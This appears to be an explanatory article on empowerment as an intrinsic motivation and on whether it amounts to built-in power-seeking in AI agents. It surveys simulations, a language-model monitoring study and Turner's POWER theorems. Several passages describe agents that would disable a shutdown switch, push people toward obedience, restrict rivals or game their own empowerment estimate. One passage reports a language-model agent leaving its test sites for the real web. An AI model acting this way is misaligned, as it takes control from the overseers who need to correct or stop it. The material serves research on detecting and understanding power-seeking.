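Information that the agent can sense but not affect doesn't count either. Chen and Prokopenko (2024) illustrate this in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* with a robot that can see a box but can't move it. A weather station with excellent instruments therefore has no empowerment, though a knowledge-seeking agent might value the information it collects.

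### Why the measure uses the best case

Measuring mutual information with every action equally likely is simpler than finding the capacity, but it can understate the agent's options. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the outcome is nearly always the same, so the mutual information is only about 0.06 nats. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) The capacity is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two outcomes, and mutual information is highest when the unusual action gets half of the probability.

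The problem gets worse over longer horizons. In another of their examples, an agent can choose between two distinct outcomes, but most long sequences of actions end in a state it can never leave. With a horizon of five steps, the value calculated with equal probabilities is equivalent to only 1.14 options, while the capacity is still equivalent to 2.

This makes empowerment an optimistic measure, because it is calculated as if the agent can avoid any mistake it knows how to avoid. A robot with perfect control of its movements has a little less empowerment at the edge of a cliff because it has fewer tiles to move to, but the danger of falling doesn't reduce its empowerment further. If its wheels sometimes slip, it loses more empowerment, because some action sequences may then end in a fall the robot didn't intend.

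### Computing it

When the outcomes are random, simply counting them no longer works. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences and adjusts them repeatedly. In each round it measures how far the outcomes of each sequence differ from the average outcome, and raises the probability of the more distinctive ones:

$$p_{new}(a) \;\propto\; p(a)\; 2^{\,D\left(p(o\mid a)\,\|\,p(o)\right)}$$

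In the example with 100 actions, the algorithm needs only one round. The unusual action leads to a state with an average probability of 1/100, so the algorithm multiplies that action's weight by 100. It multiplies each of the other weights by 100/99. After rescaling, the unusual action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the rest, which is the best possible distribution.

The difficulty is the number of sequences. The robot on the tiles has 3,125 sequences of five actions and almost 10 million sequences of ten, and Jung and colleagues note that the work in each round grows with the square of that number. For larger problems, researchers usually train a neural network to estimate a lower bound. The network, called a decoder, looks at the final observation and guesses which actions led to it. If $q(a\mid o)$ is the probability that it gives to actions $a$ after observation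 $o$, then

$$I(A;O) \;\ge\; H(A) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid O)\right]$$

The lever from the first section has four positions that each light their own lamp. If the agent chooses positions at random, $H(A)$ is 2 bits. An untrained decoder that gives each position a probability of 1/4 yields a bound of 0 bits. A decoder that gives the right position a probability of 70% yields about 1.49 bits, and a perfect one yields the true value of 2. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) expresses mutual information as the maximum of this bound over all possible decoders. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, the bound comes from Barber and Agakov, and Mohamed and Rezende later combined it with deep neural networks to estimate empowerment.

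Because the estimate is a lower bound, an agent that relies on it will undervalue any control whose effects its decoder hasn't yet learned to recognize. The agent may therefore appear more interested in power as training continues, even if its objective stays the same.

### What the agent could do and what it does

The random action sequences in the definition are only a way of scoring a situation. As Chen and Prokopenko explain, an empowerment-driven agent chooses its actual next action by asking where it would have the most empowerment afterward:

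$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathfrak{E}_n(s')$$

Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick, because every part of the goal is within reach from there. A robot that follows the rule walks to a position with many options and may then stay there without using any of them. A curious agent would move on once it had nothing left to learn there. By contrast, Salge and colleagues stress that an agent with high empowerment is satisfied even if it knows little about the rest of its world.

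*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) gives these quantities separate names. Potential empowerment measures how good a state is, while effective empowerment measures how good a set of policies is from a particular state. Suppose a robot in the corner of a large room learns 21 routines, each leading to a different tile within five steps. Its effective empowerment is then 4.39 bits, the most possible from the corner. An agent that maximizes only effective empowerment from there gains nothing by leaving, but one that seeks potential empowerment walks to the middle of the room, where it could have 5.93 bits.

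*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) notes that many methods for learning skills through mutual information maximize only effective empowerment. An experiment on such a method may therefore show how well an agent learns to use its position but reveal little about whether it would seek a more powerful one. Belikov adds that no policy can raise a state's capacity, which depends on the environment and the available actions. The agent can only learn to use the capacity it has or move to a state with more.

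A second distinction is whether the agent can respond to feedback. Klyubin and colleagues used open-loop empowerment, in which the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In closed-loop empowerment, it can react to what it sees along the way. Suppose a lever turns a lamp on or off, but the wiring is straight or crossed at random. The agent sees the wiring after its first step, and its final observation shows only the lamp. If it has to choose the lever's position in advance, its choice doesn't change the chance that the lamp ends up on, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can choose after seeing the wiring, it can reliably turn the lamp on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

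Closed-loop empowerment uses directed information, which adds up how much information the actions so far provide about each new observation, given the earlier observations. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most settings. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats the closed-loop version as the right starting point because it is more general. The difference probably matters most when an agent acts among people, whose reactions it often can't predict but can observe and respond to.

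An agent can also be wrong about how much control it has. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the environment really works, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs. A robot in the locked room that wrongly believes the door is open has an objective score of 3.17 bits and a subjective score of 4.75. Only the subjective score can guide its behavior, so the robot would leave the door alone until it learned that the door was locked.

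### The argument from living things

Animals face many situations in which a single mistake would kill them, so they can't learn to handle these by trial and error. Natural selection also gives too little feedback to prepare a species for each situation separately. Klyubin and colleagues therefore suggested that evolution might have given animals a general sense of which situations are good, one that works from local information and doesn't depend on a particular body or task.

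They found varied candidates. More sugar around a bacterium gives it more time to move and reproduce, and a chimpanzee with high status has a wider choice of mates. A person with money in the bank can do more things, and in the board game *Othello*, players who keep more moves available tend to do better. From such cases they drew the rule of thumb that someone who doesn't know what to do should choose actions that lead to more status, power, money and control. Two years later, Omohundro described much the same tendency as a danger in AI systems.

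The argument has some mathematical support. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the others, even though the calculation looked only a few steps ahead. Jung and colleagues conclude that a position with high empowerment is a good place to wait for a goal that isn't yet known. Empowerment is a poor guide when the goal is already known and lies in a dead end. It can also mislead if the world is very different just beyond the steps included in the calculation.

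A dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore avoids death without a separate instruction. Klyubin and colleagues suggest representing a predator in the maze this way, so that cells from which the agent can't escape would have low empowerment.

Whether living things work this way is much less certain. Salge and colleagues separate three hypotheses: that animals without a specific goal behave as if they maximized empowerment, that evolution increases the empowerment of organisms, and that empowerment produces useful behavior in AI. They say existing work settles none of them. Klyubin and colleagues simulated the evolution of sensors for an agent near a signal source. The sensors came to measure the agent's position close to the source and only its direction farther away. But the simulation selected sensors for their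 empowerment, so it can't show that nature does the same. As a better test, Salge and colleagues propose evolving agents for some other objective and seeing whether their empowerment rises anyway.

There are also obvious exceptions. A young barnacle can swim, but it then cements itself to a rock for life, giving up nearly all of its freedom to move in exchange for a good place to feed. The qualifier "everything else being equal" excludes such cases, but that condition rarely holds in nature.

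### Is this built-in power-seeking?

Maximizing empowerment is a form of power seeking, at least for control that the agent can sense within its horizon. The robot in the locked room gains 1.58 bits of empowerment from an open door, regardless of what lies outside. That gain explains its interest in the door without any other goal, and the robot continues to value the option no matter what it has already found.

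The formula treats people like any other part of the environment. Suppose the agent can ask a person to do one of four jobs and see which one they do. If the person always complies, the agent gets 2 bits of empowerment, the same as from the lever with four lamps. If they comply 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other jobs at random, it gets about 0.64 bits. If their choice doesn't depend on the request, it gets none. The agent therefore has a reason to make people more obedient, even if it has no use for the work. Salge and colleagues report that in some shared environments one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense, although in others all the agents can have high empowerment.

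Protection against shutdown also raises empowerment. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will switch the robot off during its next five steps, and that its sensor then gives the same blank reading whatever it had planned. On the open floor, its empowerment falls by 20%, from 5.93 to 4.74 bits. Disabling the switch would restore 1.19 bits, more than the robot would gain from doubling the number of tiles within reach. A knowledge seeker loses less from a shutdown as it learns more, but this robot's loss would stay the same. The robot would still accept this risk to keep its options, because a corner where nobody could switch it off would give it only 4.39 bits.

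The agent might also try to change itself. Klyubin and colleagues say an agent can maximize empowerment by moving to a better part of the world or by improving its own sensors and actuators. The robot's empowerment over five steps can never exceed 11.6 bits, because it has only 3,125 possible action sequences and the base-2 logarithm of 3,125 is about 11.6. Near this limit, it can gain much more only by acquiring new kinds of action or acting faster.

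Several features of the measure limit this appetite for power or direct it elsewhere.

By choosing the agent's sensor, a designer can choose which parts of the world count toward its empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the sensor as a matrix that selects the components the agent seeks to control. If people's behavior isn't among them, the agent gains nothing directly from controlling people. But it could still treat them as obstacles, because a person standing in a doorway would lower its empowerment by blocking some paths. In the earlier box example, a box that the robot could neither push nor sense had this effect, lowering the robot's empowerment slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits.

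**Horizon.** In a maze of 100 cells, a robot that looks 100 steps ahead can get from any cell to any other. Its empowerment is about 6.64 bits everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they had to act through limited humans to find anything meaningful to do. Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the robot's observation includes a record of all its own actions. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different observation, so the robot has 11.6 bits even in the locked room. It would be indifferent to whether the door was locked, but not to whether it was itself switched off.

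**Resources.** A resource affects empowerment only if it changes what the agent could do and sense before the horizon. Five-step empowerment is the same whether the battery has enough charge for ten steps or 1,000. Saving energy doesn't increase empowerment either, which is why *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accounts for energy use separately by measuring empowerment per joule.

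This last limit depends on how the designer uses the score. A robot that only compares the five-step empowerment of its possible next positions will ignore a key six steps away. But *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that a deployed objective would add up the score over all the states an agent visits. A robot that planned for a high total over 1,000 steps would fetch the key and want the larger battery. It would want them instrumentally, for the options they could give it later, in addition to its built-in interest in the options it has now.

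The control the agent seeks also doesn't have to be useful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a board with seven switches. At each of three steps, a person can flip one switch or none, which allows $8^3 = 512$ different histories and gives an empowerment of 9 bits. None of the switches does anything the person wants. An alternative that lets them reach any of four goals they might have gives only 3.70 bits. An agent that maximized its own empowerment would prefer the board.

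The extreme case is Ring and Orseau's delusion box. An agent that can program the box chooses exactly what it observes next, so if its sensor has 1,000 pixels that can each be on or off, it has 1,000 bits of empowerment after a single step. Its control over the sensor is real, so it can get this score without forgetting anything or deceiving itself. Influence over the outside world couldn't raise the score, because the agent can already produce every pattern the sensor can show. The agent might lose interest in doors and people, but it would still have to keep the box working and prevent anyone from switching it off.

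## What empowerment-maximizing agents do in experiments

The robot on the tiles could gain empowerment mainly by moving to a better place. An agent that can also dig, build and carry things can change how many options a place offers. Researchers have tested such agents in simulated worlds. The early agents had an exact model of their world, while more recent ones learn from experience.

### Rebuilding a world of blocks

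Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, placed an agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the game *Minecraft*. The agent could carry one block at a time. On each turn it could move in one of four directions, pick up or place a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. Its empowerment was the logarithm of the number of different places where it could be 15 turns later. Blocks affected empowerment only by changing where the agent could go.

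With 12 actions per turn, there are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 actions, far too many to check. Salge and colleagues instead tried 1,000 random sequences in an exact simulation of the world and counted the different places they led to. The agent then took whichever single action gave the highest count. This shortcut favors places the agent can reach in many ways. If one sequence in 1,000 leads to a place, that place has about a 63% chance of turning up in the sample. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance is about 10%. The agent therefore tended to prefer options that a single obstacle couldn't easily remove.

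The same program controlled three different bodies in a world 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, with earth filling the lowest five layers.

| Body | Typical behavior over 1,000 turns |
|---|---|
| Climbs one block at a time | Digs down and uses the blocks to build staircases |
| Walks but can't climb | Stays on the surface and changes almost nothing |
| Flies | Digs out the middle of the world and destroys the blocks |

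The agent that couldn't climb stayed on the surface because it could never have got out of a hole. Its score still included the places below, since it could have dug down to them, even though it couldn't then have returned to the places above. Salge and colleagues mention a stricter measure, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only places the agent could return from.

The researchers also estimated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have had in the builder's position. The climber and the flyer each built a world that suited its own body better than the other's. While the climber was building, the flyer's estimated empowerment varied wildly, because the climber's calculations didn't include flying. An agent that rebuilds its surroundings to increase its own options may increase other agents' options too, but only by accident.

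Another experiment added lava, which killed the agent on contact. The agent started on the smaller side of a world divided by a lava stream. Within 50 turns, it usually picked up a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. Picking up the block and placing it on the lava each increased the number of places the agent could reach within 15 turns, so it built a bridge without planning to.

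When the lava could spread across the whole world, the agent ignored it until the lava began to cut off places within reach. The agent then usually built a small island, sometimes only a single block, and did nothing more once it was there. In other runs it dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. It never died in about 50 trials. Salge and colleagues had set no penalty for death, but the loss of empowerment was enough to make the agent avoid it.

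They acknowledge that a penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent safe. But that agent would have had no reason to keep digging once it was safe in its cave, whereas the empowerment maximizer went on to dig a network of tunnels.

### One policy to gain options and another to use them

In a larger world, an agent has to learn what its actions do and which situations give it the most control. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) found that in small grid worlds, an empowerment-inspired bonus helped agents that had a task about as much as a curiosity bonus did. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Catherine Ji and colleagues trained agents in much larger environments without giving them any task.

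Their method, called SEE for "Skills Estimate Empowerment", trains two policies together. The skill policy receives a random skill label, and a classifier predicts that label from the state in which the skill began and a later state. The skill policy earns more reward when the label is easier to predict, so it learns to produce different results for different labels. The classifier works like the decoder described earlier, but it predicts skills instead of actions. Its success gives a lower bound on the empowerment of the starting state.

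Suppose an agent has 16 equally likely skills. In the middle of a room, each skill leads to a different place and the classifier always identifies the skill correctly, so the estimate is 4 bits. In a corner, the walls limit the skills to four places, with four skills leading to each. The classifier can then give the correct skill a probability of only 1/4, and the estimate falls to 2 bits.

The potential policy uses this estimate as its reward and learns to move to states from which many skills work. In the example, it would walk to the middle of the room. In each episode, the potential policy acts for the first 100 steps and then a randomly chosen skill takes over. Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing power and then spending it. The handover also makes the agent practice its skills in the places it has learned to seek out. When the researchers instead trained both policies from the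 original starting position, the potential policy often failed to find good positions.

### Controlling a ball and three cubes

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with two earlier methods that use neural networks to estimate and maximize empowerment. VIM trains a network to infer the agent's actions from their outcome, while LatentGCE learns a simplified model of the environment whose channel capacity is easy to calculate. Two of the three tests used a simulated walking robot called the ant in a closed arena with a ball. The third, BuilderBench, used a robotic gripper and three cubes.

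| Test | What counts as control | SEE | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | The robot's body and position, and the ball | Walks to the center of the arena and stays there | Barely move |
| AntSoccer | Only the ball's position | Walks to the ball, then kicks it in different directions | Don't consistently approach the ball |
| BuilderBench | Only the cubes' positions | Moves behind the cubes, then knocks them in different directions | Disturb the cubes but don't stay near them |

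The walk to the center agrees with the theory in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, which formally links a state's potential empowerment to how central it is. In AntSoccer, the LatentGCE agent sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the agent should have less control over it.

The comparison may understate what the earlier methods can do. Neither had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. Their version of VIM also failed to find the best positions in two much simpler tests, a pendulum and a ball in a box. Even so, SEE learned useful positions in all three environments without any reward for reaching them.

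An agent can raise its estimated empowerment by exploiting the way researchers measure it, without becoming more powerful. In one variant of the Ant test, the classifier learned to recognize skills from tiny movements, so estimated empowerment was high even though the robot hardly moved. To prevent this, the standard method adds noise to the classifier's input, which hides very small changes.

### Tools, houses and survival

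Craftax-Classic is a faster version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights monsters. Its 22 achievements include making a pickaxe. SEE received no reward for them, but Ji and colleagues used them to measure what it had learned. After a billion steps of training, it unlocked 7 or 8 achievements per game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of intrinsic exploration. Human experts unlocked all 22 in 5 of the 100 games recorded for *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021).

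In one game, the potential policy gathered wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From there, the agent used different skills to make a pickaxe, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. Its estimated empowerment also increased during training. A version with a different reward unlocked more than nine achievements, but its scores were not a valid estimate of empowerment.

For this game, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, the list of things it carries. The agent could still see its health, hunger and surroundings when choosing its actions. The researchers left health out because empowerment over health includes the ability to lower it, so the objective would reward an agent for being able to starve itself. If health had ten levels, an agent that could reliably bring itself to any of them would have 3.32 bits of empowerment over its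 health, while one that could only keep itself perfectly healthy would have none.

Empowerment was meant to work without a task, but here the designers had to decide which kinds of control were worth having. Their choice makes it less surprising that the agents gathered resources. An agent with wood and tools can produce many more inventories than one with nothing, so having materials directly raised its score. Similarly, the robot in the arena sought out the ball only when the ball's position was all that counted. The formula was the same in every case, but the designers' choice of what to measure determined which resources the agent pursued.

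The agents' survival is more informative, because health wasn't part of the score. They learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, which let them keep changing their inventories. Ji and colleagues compared them with an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. That agent learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

Early in training, the agents built "houses" from plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appeared. Ji and colleagues show selected examples from all five training runs but don't report how often the agents built houses or whether the houses kept them alive. Placing a plant or a table also changes the inventory, which makes a skill easier to recognize, so the agents may have had a reason to place these objects even when they didn't need shelter.

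Agents with other objectives build shelters in this game too. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, a learning agent called DreamerV2 dug caves and closed the entrances with stones. An expert agent in *CrafterDojo* (2025) built a shelter on water to sleep safely. Once it could unlock no more achievements, that expert ended its games early unless its designers added a penalty for dying, which an empowerment maximizer does not need.

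### Several empowered agents together

In April 2026, Tristan Shah and colleagues studied what happens when several agents maximize empowerment in the same environment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, each agent treats the effects of other agents' actions as noise in its own channel. In the simplest case, its empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}=\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

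where $S$ is the variation that the agent's own actions can produce in what it senses, and $N$ is the variation from everything else. If $S$ is 15 and $N$ is 1, the agent has 2 bits. If a neighbor's actions raise $N$ to 5, it has 1 bit. It can win back the lost bit by becoming stronger or by reducing its neighbor's influence.

Shah and colleagues first connected two motorized pendulums with an elastic cord. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum, and its empowerment measured only its control over that pendulum's angle. An agent has the most empowerment when its pendulum is upright, because a small push can then send the pendulum either way.

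When one agent was much stronger, it usually held its own pendulum upright and used the cord to restrict the other. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, although each generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated. Although the weaker agent's angle wasn't part of the stronger agent's score, the stronger agent restricted the weaker one because doing so gave it more control over its own pendulum. If the same holds for more complicated agents, cooperation between equally strong empowerment-maximizing agents gives little reason to expect a much stronger one to cooperate.

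The researchers then changed the right-hand agent's objective to maximizing its partner's empowerment. The left-hand agent could now get upright with much less strength, and with even less when the helper was stronger. A stronger agent could therefore restrict or help the other, depending on whose empowerment it maximized.

The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents, each with a tendency to match its neighbors' direction. When the agents did not maximize empowerment, the whole flock soon moved the same way and its members lost most of their individual control. When each agent maximized control over its own direction, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 experiment by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different views of their neighbors available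 as possible. Those agents formed a single, aligned flock, so what agents sense can affect how they behave in groups too.

In a flock of 100 agents, the researchers had all the others maximize the empowerment of one leader. The leader moved against the flock, while the rest lined up and gave up their freedom to choose a direction. This is a simple case of the conflict between the person an AI assists and a bystander, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines.

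These agents couldn't bargain or retaliate. Each chose its next move as if the others would do nothing at that moment. People's responses matter more in practice, and an agent that could predict those responses might find cooperation more useful or domination easier.

### Can empowerment reveal a power-seeking language model?

Researchers can also measure empowerment in agents that were never trained to maximize it. *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, a project plan from the AI safety research program MATS, proposed using empowerment to detect language-model agents that gain unintended power. The published work focuses more on measuring how capable an agent is.

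Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed EELMA, a method that estimates an agent's effective empowerment, the influence it actually exerts, from records of what it saw and did. EELMA measures how much knowing the agent's action improves predictions of later text from the current text. If a web page would appear 10% of the time anyway but 40% of the time after a particular click, the click gets 2 bits of credit when that page appears. The estimate is the average credit over many actions.

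Song and colleagues first checked the estimates in a text-based grid world and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four areas, models with higher estimated empowerment did better at their tasks, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page.

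Two other failures matter more for detecting power-seeking:

- **Leaving the test environment.** On tasks in a copy of Reddit, a Qwen model went to outside websites in about 40% of its attempts, often the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment although it did poorly at the tasks. As a measure of skill, the estimate was misleading, but a monitor for unintended access should notice exactly this kind of behavior.
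- **Producing errors.** In a customer-service test where every model did badly, small models invented many kinds of invalid commands. These produced varied error messages, which EELMA counted as influence. A monitor based on the estimate could therefore raise an alarm about an agent that was merely incompetent.

In the test closest to power-seeking, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a store's administration site, so agents had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign reflects error in the estimate. EELMA identified an important gain in access without being given a definition of a password.

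But the agent needed to log in to do its assigned work, so this doesn't show that it was seeking power. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking. A better test would compare how often an agent uses the password when its task requires access and when it doesn't. The measure also misses indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, such as persuading an administrator to hand over a password.

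### What games without people leave out

The experiments support the prediction that maximizing empowerment leads agents to protect themselves and acquire the means of control, even without a task. The tunnel and pendulum experiments are especially good evidence. In the tunnels, the agent kept expanding its options after it was safe, and with the pendulums, the agent restricted a rival that it had no direct interest in controlling. It is much less clear how far this behavior would go in the real world.

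In Craftax-Classic, nobody owned the trees, and the characters that threatened the agents were monsters. The agents had no opportunity to learn how to respond to a person who wanted the same wood, who might trade with them, object or ask others for help. No one in the game could switch the agents off, either. Avoiding a zombie is evidence of self-preservation, but it doesn't show whether an agent would deceive or threaten someone who wanted to shut it down.

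The games also limited how much power an agent could gain, since it couldn't copy itself, buy more computing time or rewrite its own program. In Craftax-Classic, the agents weighted a reward 100 steps away at less than 1% of an immediate one, so they had little reason to plan far ahead. An agent with a longer horizon might save resources or prepare for threats that these agents ignored.

Researchers could test some of this by adding a second character who needs the same wood and can end the game with a switch. They could then compare an empowerment maximizer with agents rewarded for survival or for a task, and record how often each one takes the last of the wood or blocks the way to the switch.

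## Is power-seeking instrumental or built in? Two formal results

We can't tell from watching an agent gather wood whether its power-seeking is built in or instrumental. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open, which makes this kind of power-seeking instrumental. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that the ideal reward-maximizing agent also seeks power for its own sake, and that similar concerns apply to an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity. Turner and colleagues' theorems are correct but mostly don't cover curiosity, and Hayashi and Takahashi's argument fails at its central steps.

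### Power as average success

In Turner and colleagues' setup, an agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and receives a fixed reward in each. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most reward it can expect to collect from state $s$ onward under the reward function $R$, if each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate $\gamma$. A patient agent has a $\gamma$ close to 1. The POWER of a state is an average over many possible reward functions, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$:

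$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Turner and colleagues compare three states:

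| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER as $\gamma$ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Stay forever | 1/2 |
| Middle state | Stay, or visit a neighboring state and come straight back | 7/12, or about 0.58 |
| Freest state | Stay, or move to a neighboring state and remain there | 2/3 |

In the dead end, the agent gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the freest state, it can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. In the middle state, it can collect the reward of a better neighbor only every second step, so its reward alternates between averages of 2/3 and 1/2, for an overall average of 7/12.

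These values depend on $\mathcal D$. If every reward function in the distribution rewarded only the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed to compare states without relying on a particular guess about the agent's goals.

### What "most reward functions" means

Their solution is to take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, a set of variants they call an orbit. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places where it could stay, and the four possible endings have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign those rewards. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and one of the places in the room has it in the other 18, so entering the room is the better choice in three quarters of the variants.

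In the general proof, whenever an assignment of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a place in the room makes the room the best choice. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favor the room as favor shutdown.

To state this precisely, let $\mathcal F(s)$ be the set of visit patterns available from state $s$. Each policy has one pattern, which records how often the agent would be in each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every useful pattern in $\mathcal F(s')$ into one in $\mathcal F(s)$, where a useful pattern is one that is uniquely best for at least one reward function. Then, for every distribution $\mathcal D$ of bounded rewards and every discount rate from 0 to 1,

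$$\#\{\mathcal D' : \text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s)>\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s')\}\;\ge\;\#\{\mathcal D' : \text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s)<\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s')\}$$

where $\mathcal D'$ ranges over the orbit of $\mathcal D$. A companion result covers actions. If two actions lead to regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and one region contains a copy of the other in this sense, then entering the larger region is optimal for at least as many variants.

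Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also proved a more widely applicable theorem for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. This average depends only on where the agent ends up, and for most reward functions it does not end up in any one particular resting state. It might still pass through an ordinary resting state, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In *Pac-Man*, with the usual maze and ghosts but arbitrary rewards, most reward functions favor staying alive, because death leads to a single final screen while survival leads to thousands of other possibilities.

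None of these agents has POWER in its reward function, so their interest in staying alive is instrumental. The action that leads to more POWER also isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This happens, for instance, when an agent can enter a room directly or through a hallway, and can stay in the hallway or in either of two places in the room. The hallway keeps all three places available, but going through it delays an agent whose favorite place is in the room.

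### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

A dead end scores lower than a state with many options on both POWER and empowerment. Turner and colleagues describe cases in which the two measures give different results and argue that POWER's results are more sensible.

One problem with empowerment is that it requires a choice of horizon. Suppose a robot in a hallway must enter one of two side rooms and then return to the hallway. After one step it could be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps it is certain to be back in the hallway, so its empowerment is 0. The value keeps alternating between 1 and 0 as the horizon grows. POWER takes all future steps into account and settles at 7/12 for random rewards like those above.

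Empowerment also doesn't account for what happens on the way. In each of two buildings, a robot passes through one of two black rooms and then ends up in one of two red rooms. In the first building, each black room leads only to the red room on the same side, while in the second, both black rooms lead to both red rooms. The robot has 1 bit of empowerment over one step and 1 bit over two steps in either building. But if the left black room and the right red room are each worth 1, it can collect both rewards only in the second building. With random rewards, the best route is worth about 1.23 on average in the first building and 1.33 in the second.

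Turner and colleagues accept that one could repair empowerment by counting whole paths instead of final states, which would give the second building 2 bits and the first only 1. They still prefer POWER because it measures how well the agent could achieve goals. Turner (2022) also writes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that POWER seems better than empowerment. If calculated over a person's own possible goals, POWER would also give a low score to the board of useless switches, which gives the person a lot of empowerment but nothing they want. However, someone has to specify the possible goals before POWER can be calculated, while an agent can calculate its empowerment without any.

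Both measures assume that the agent makes the best use of its options. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that everyone has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best one that exists. Suppose an agent could settle in any of five final states with random rewards. If it knows nothing about its environment and acts at random, its POWER is 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 if it can reach all five. Learning therefore raises an agent's POWER even if the agent learns only out of curiosity and never uses what it knows.

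### Does the theorem cover curiosity?

Turner and colleagues treat curiosity as something that might shape an agent's reward, and cite the Atari agents that learned to avoid dying as an example of instrumental behavior. But in their theorems each state has a fixed reward, whereas information gain depends on history. An agent may gain 1 bit of information from the first flip of a switch and none from the second, even if the switch and lamp are in the same state both times.

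The obvious repair is to include everything the agent has observed in the definition of a state. This causes several difficulties:

- **The number of states.** An agent that keeps running has no limit on the number of histories it might have, while the theorems assume a finite number of states.
- **Average reward.** The theorem about shutdown concerns agents that maximize their long-run average. In the maze with at most 6.6 bits to learn, the average information gain approaches zero whatever the agent does, and it is also zero after shutdown. A curious agent that maximized this average would be indifferent to shutdown. One that maximized its total would not be, as long as it still had something to learn.
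- **Reassigned rewards.** Bayes' rule determines how much an agent learns in each history. If we reassign those scores at random, most variants reward histories in which the agent learned nothing, so a majority among them is weak evidence about an agent that is really curious.

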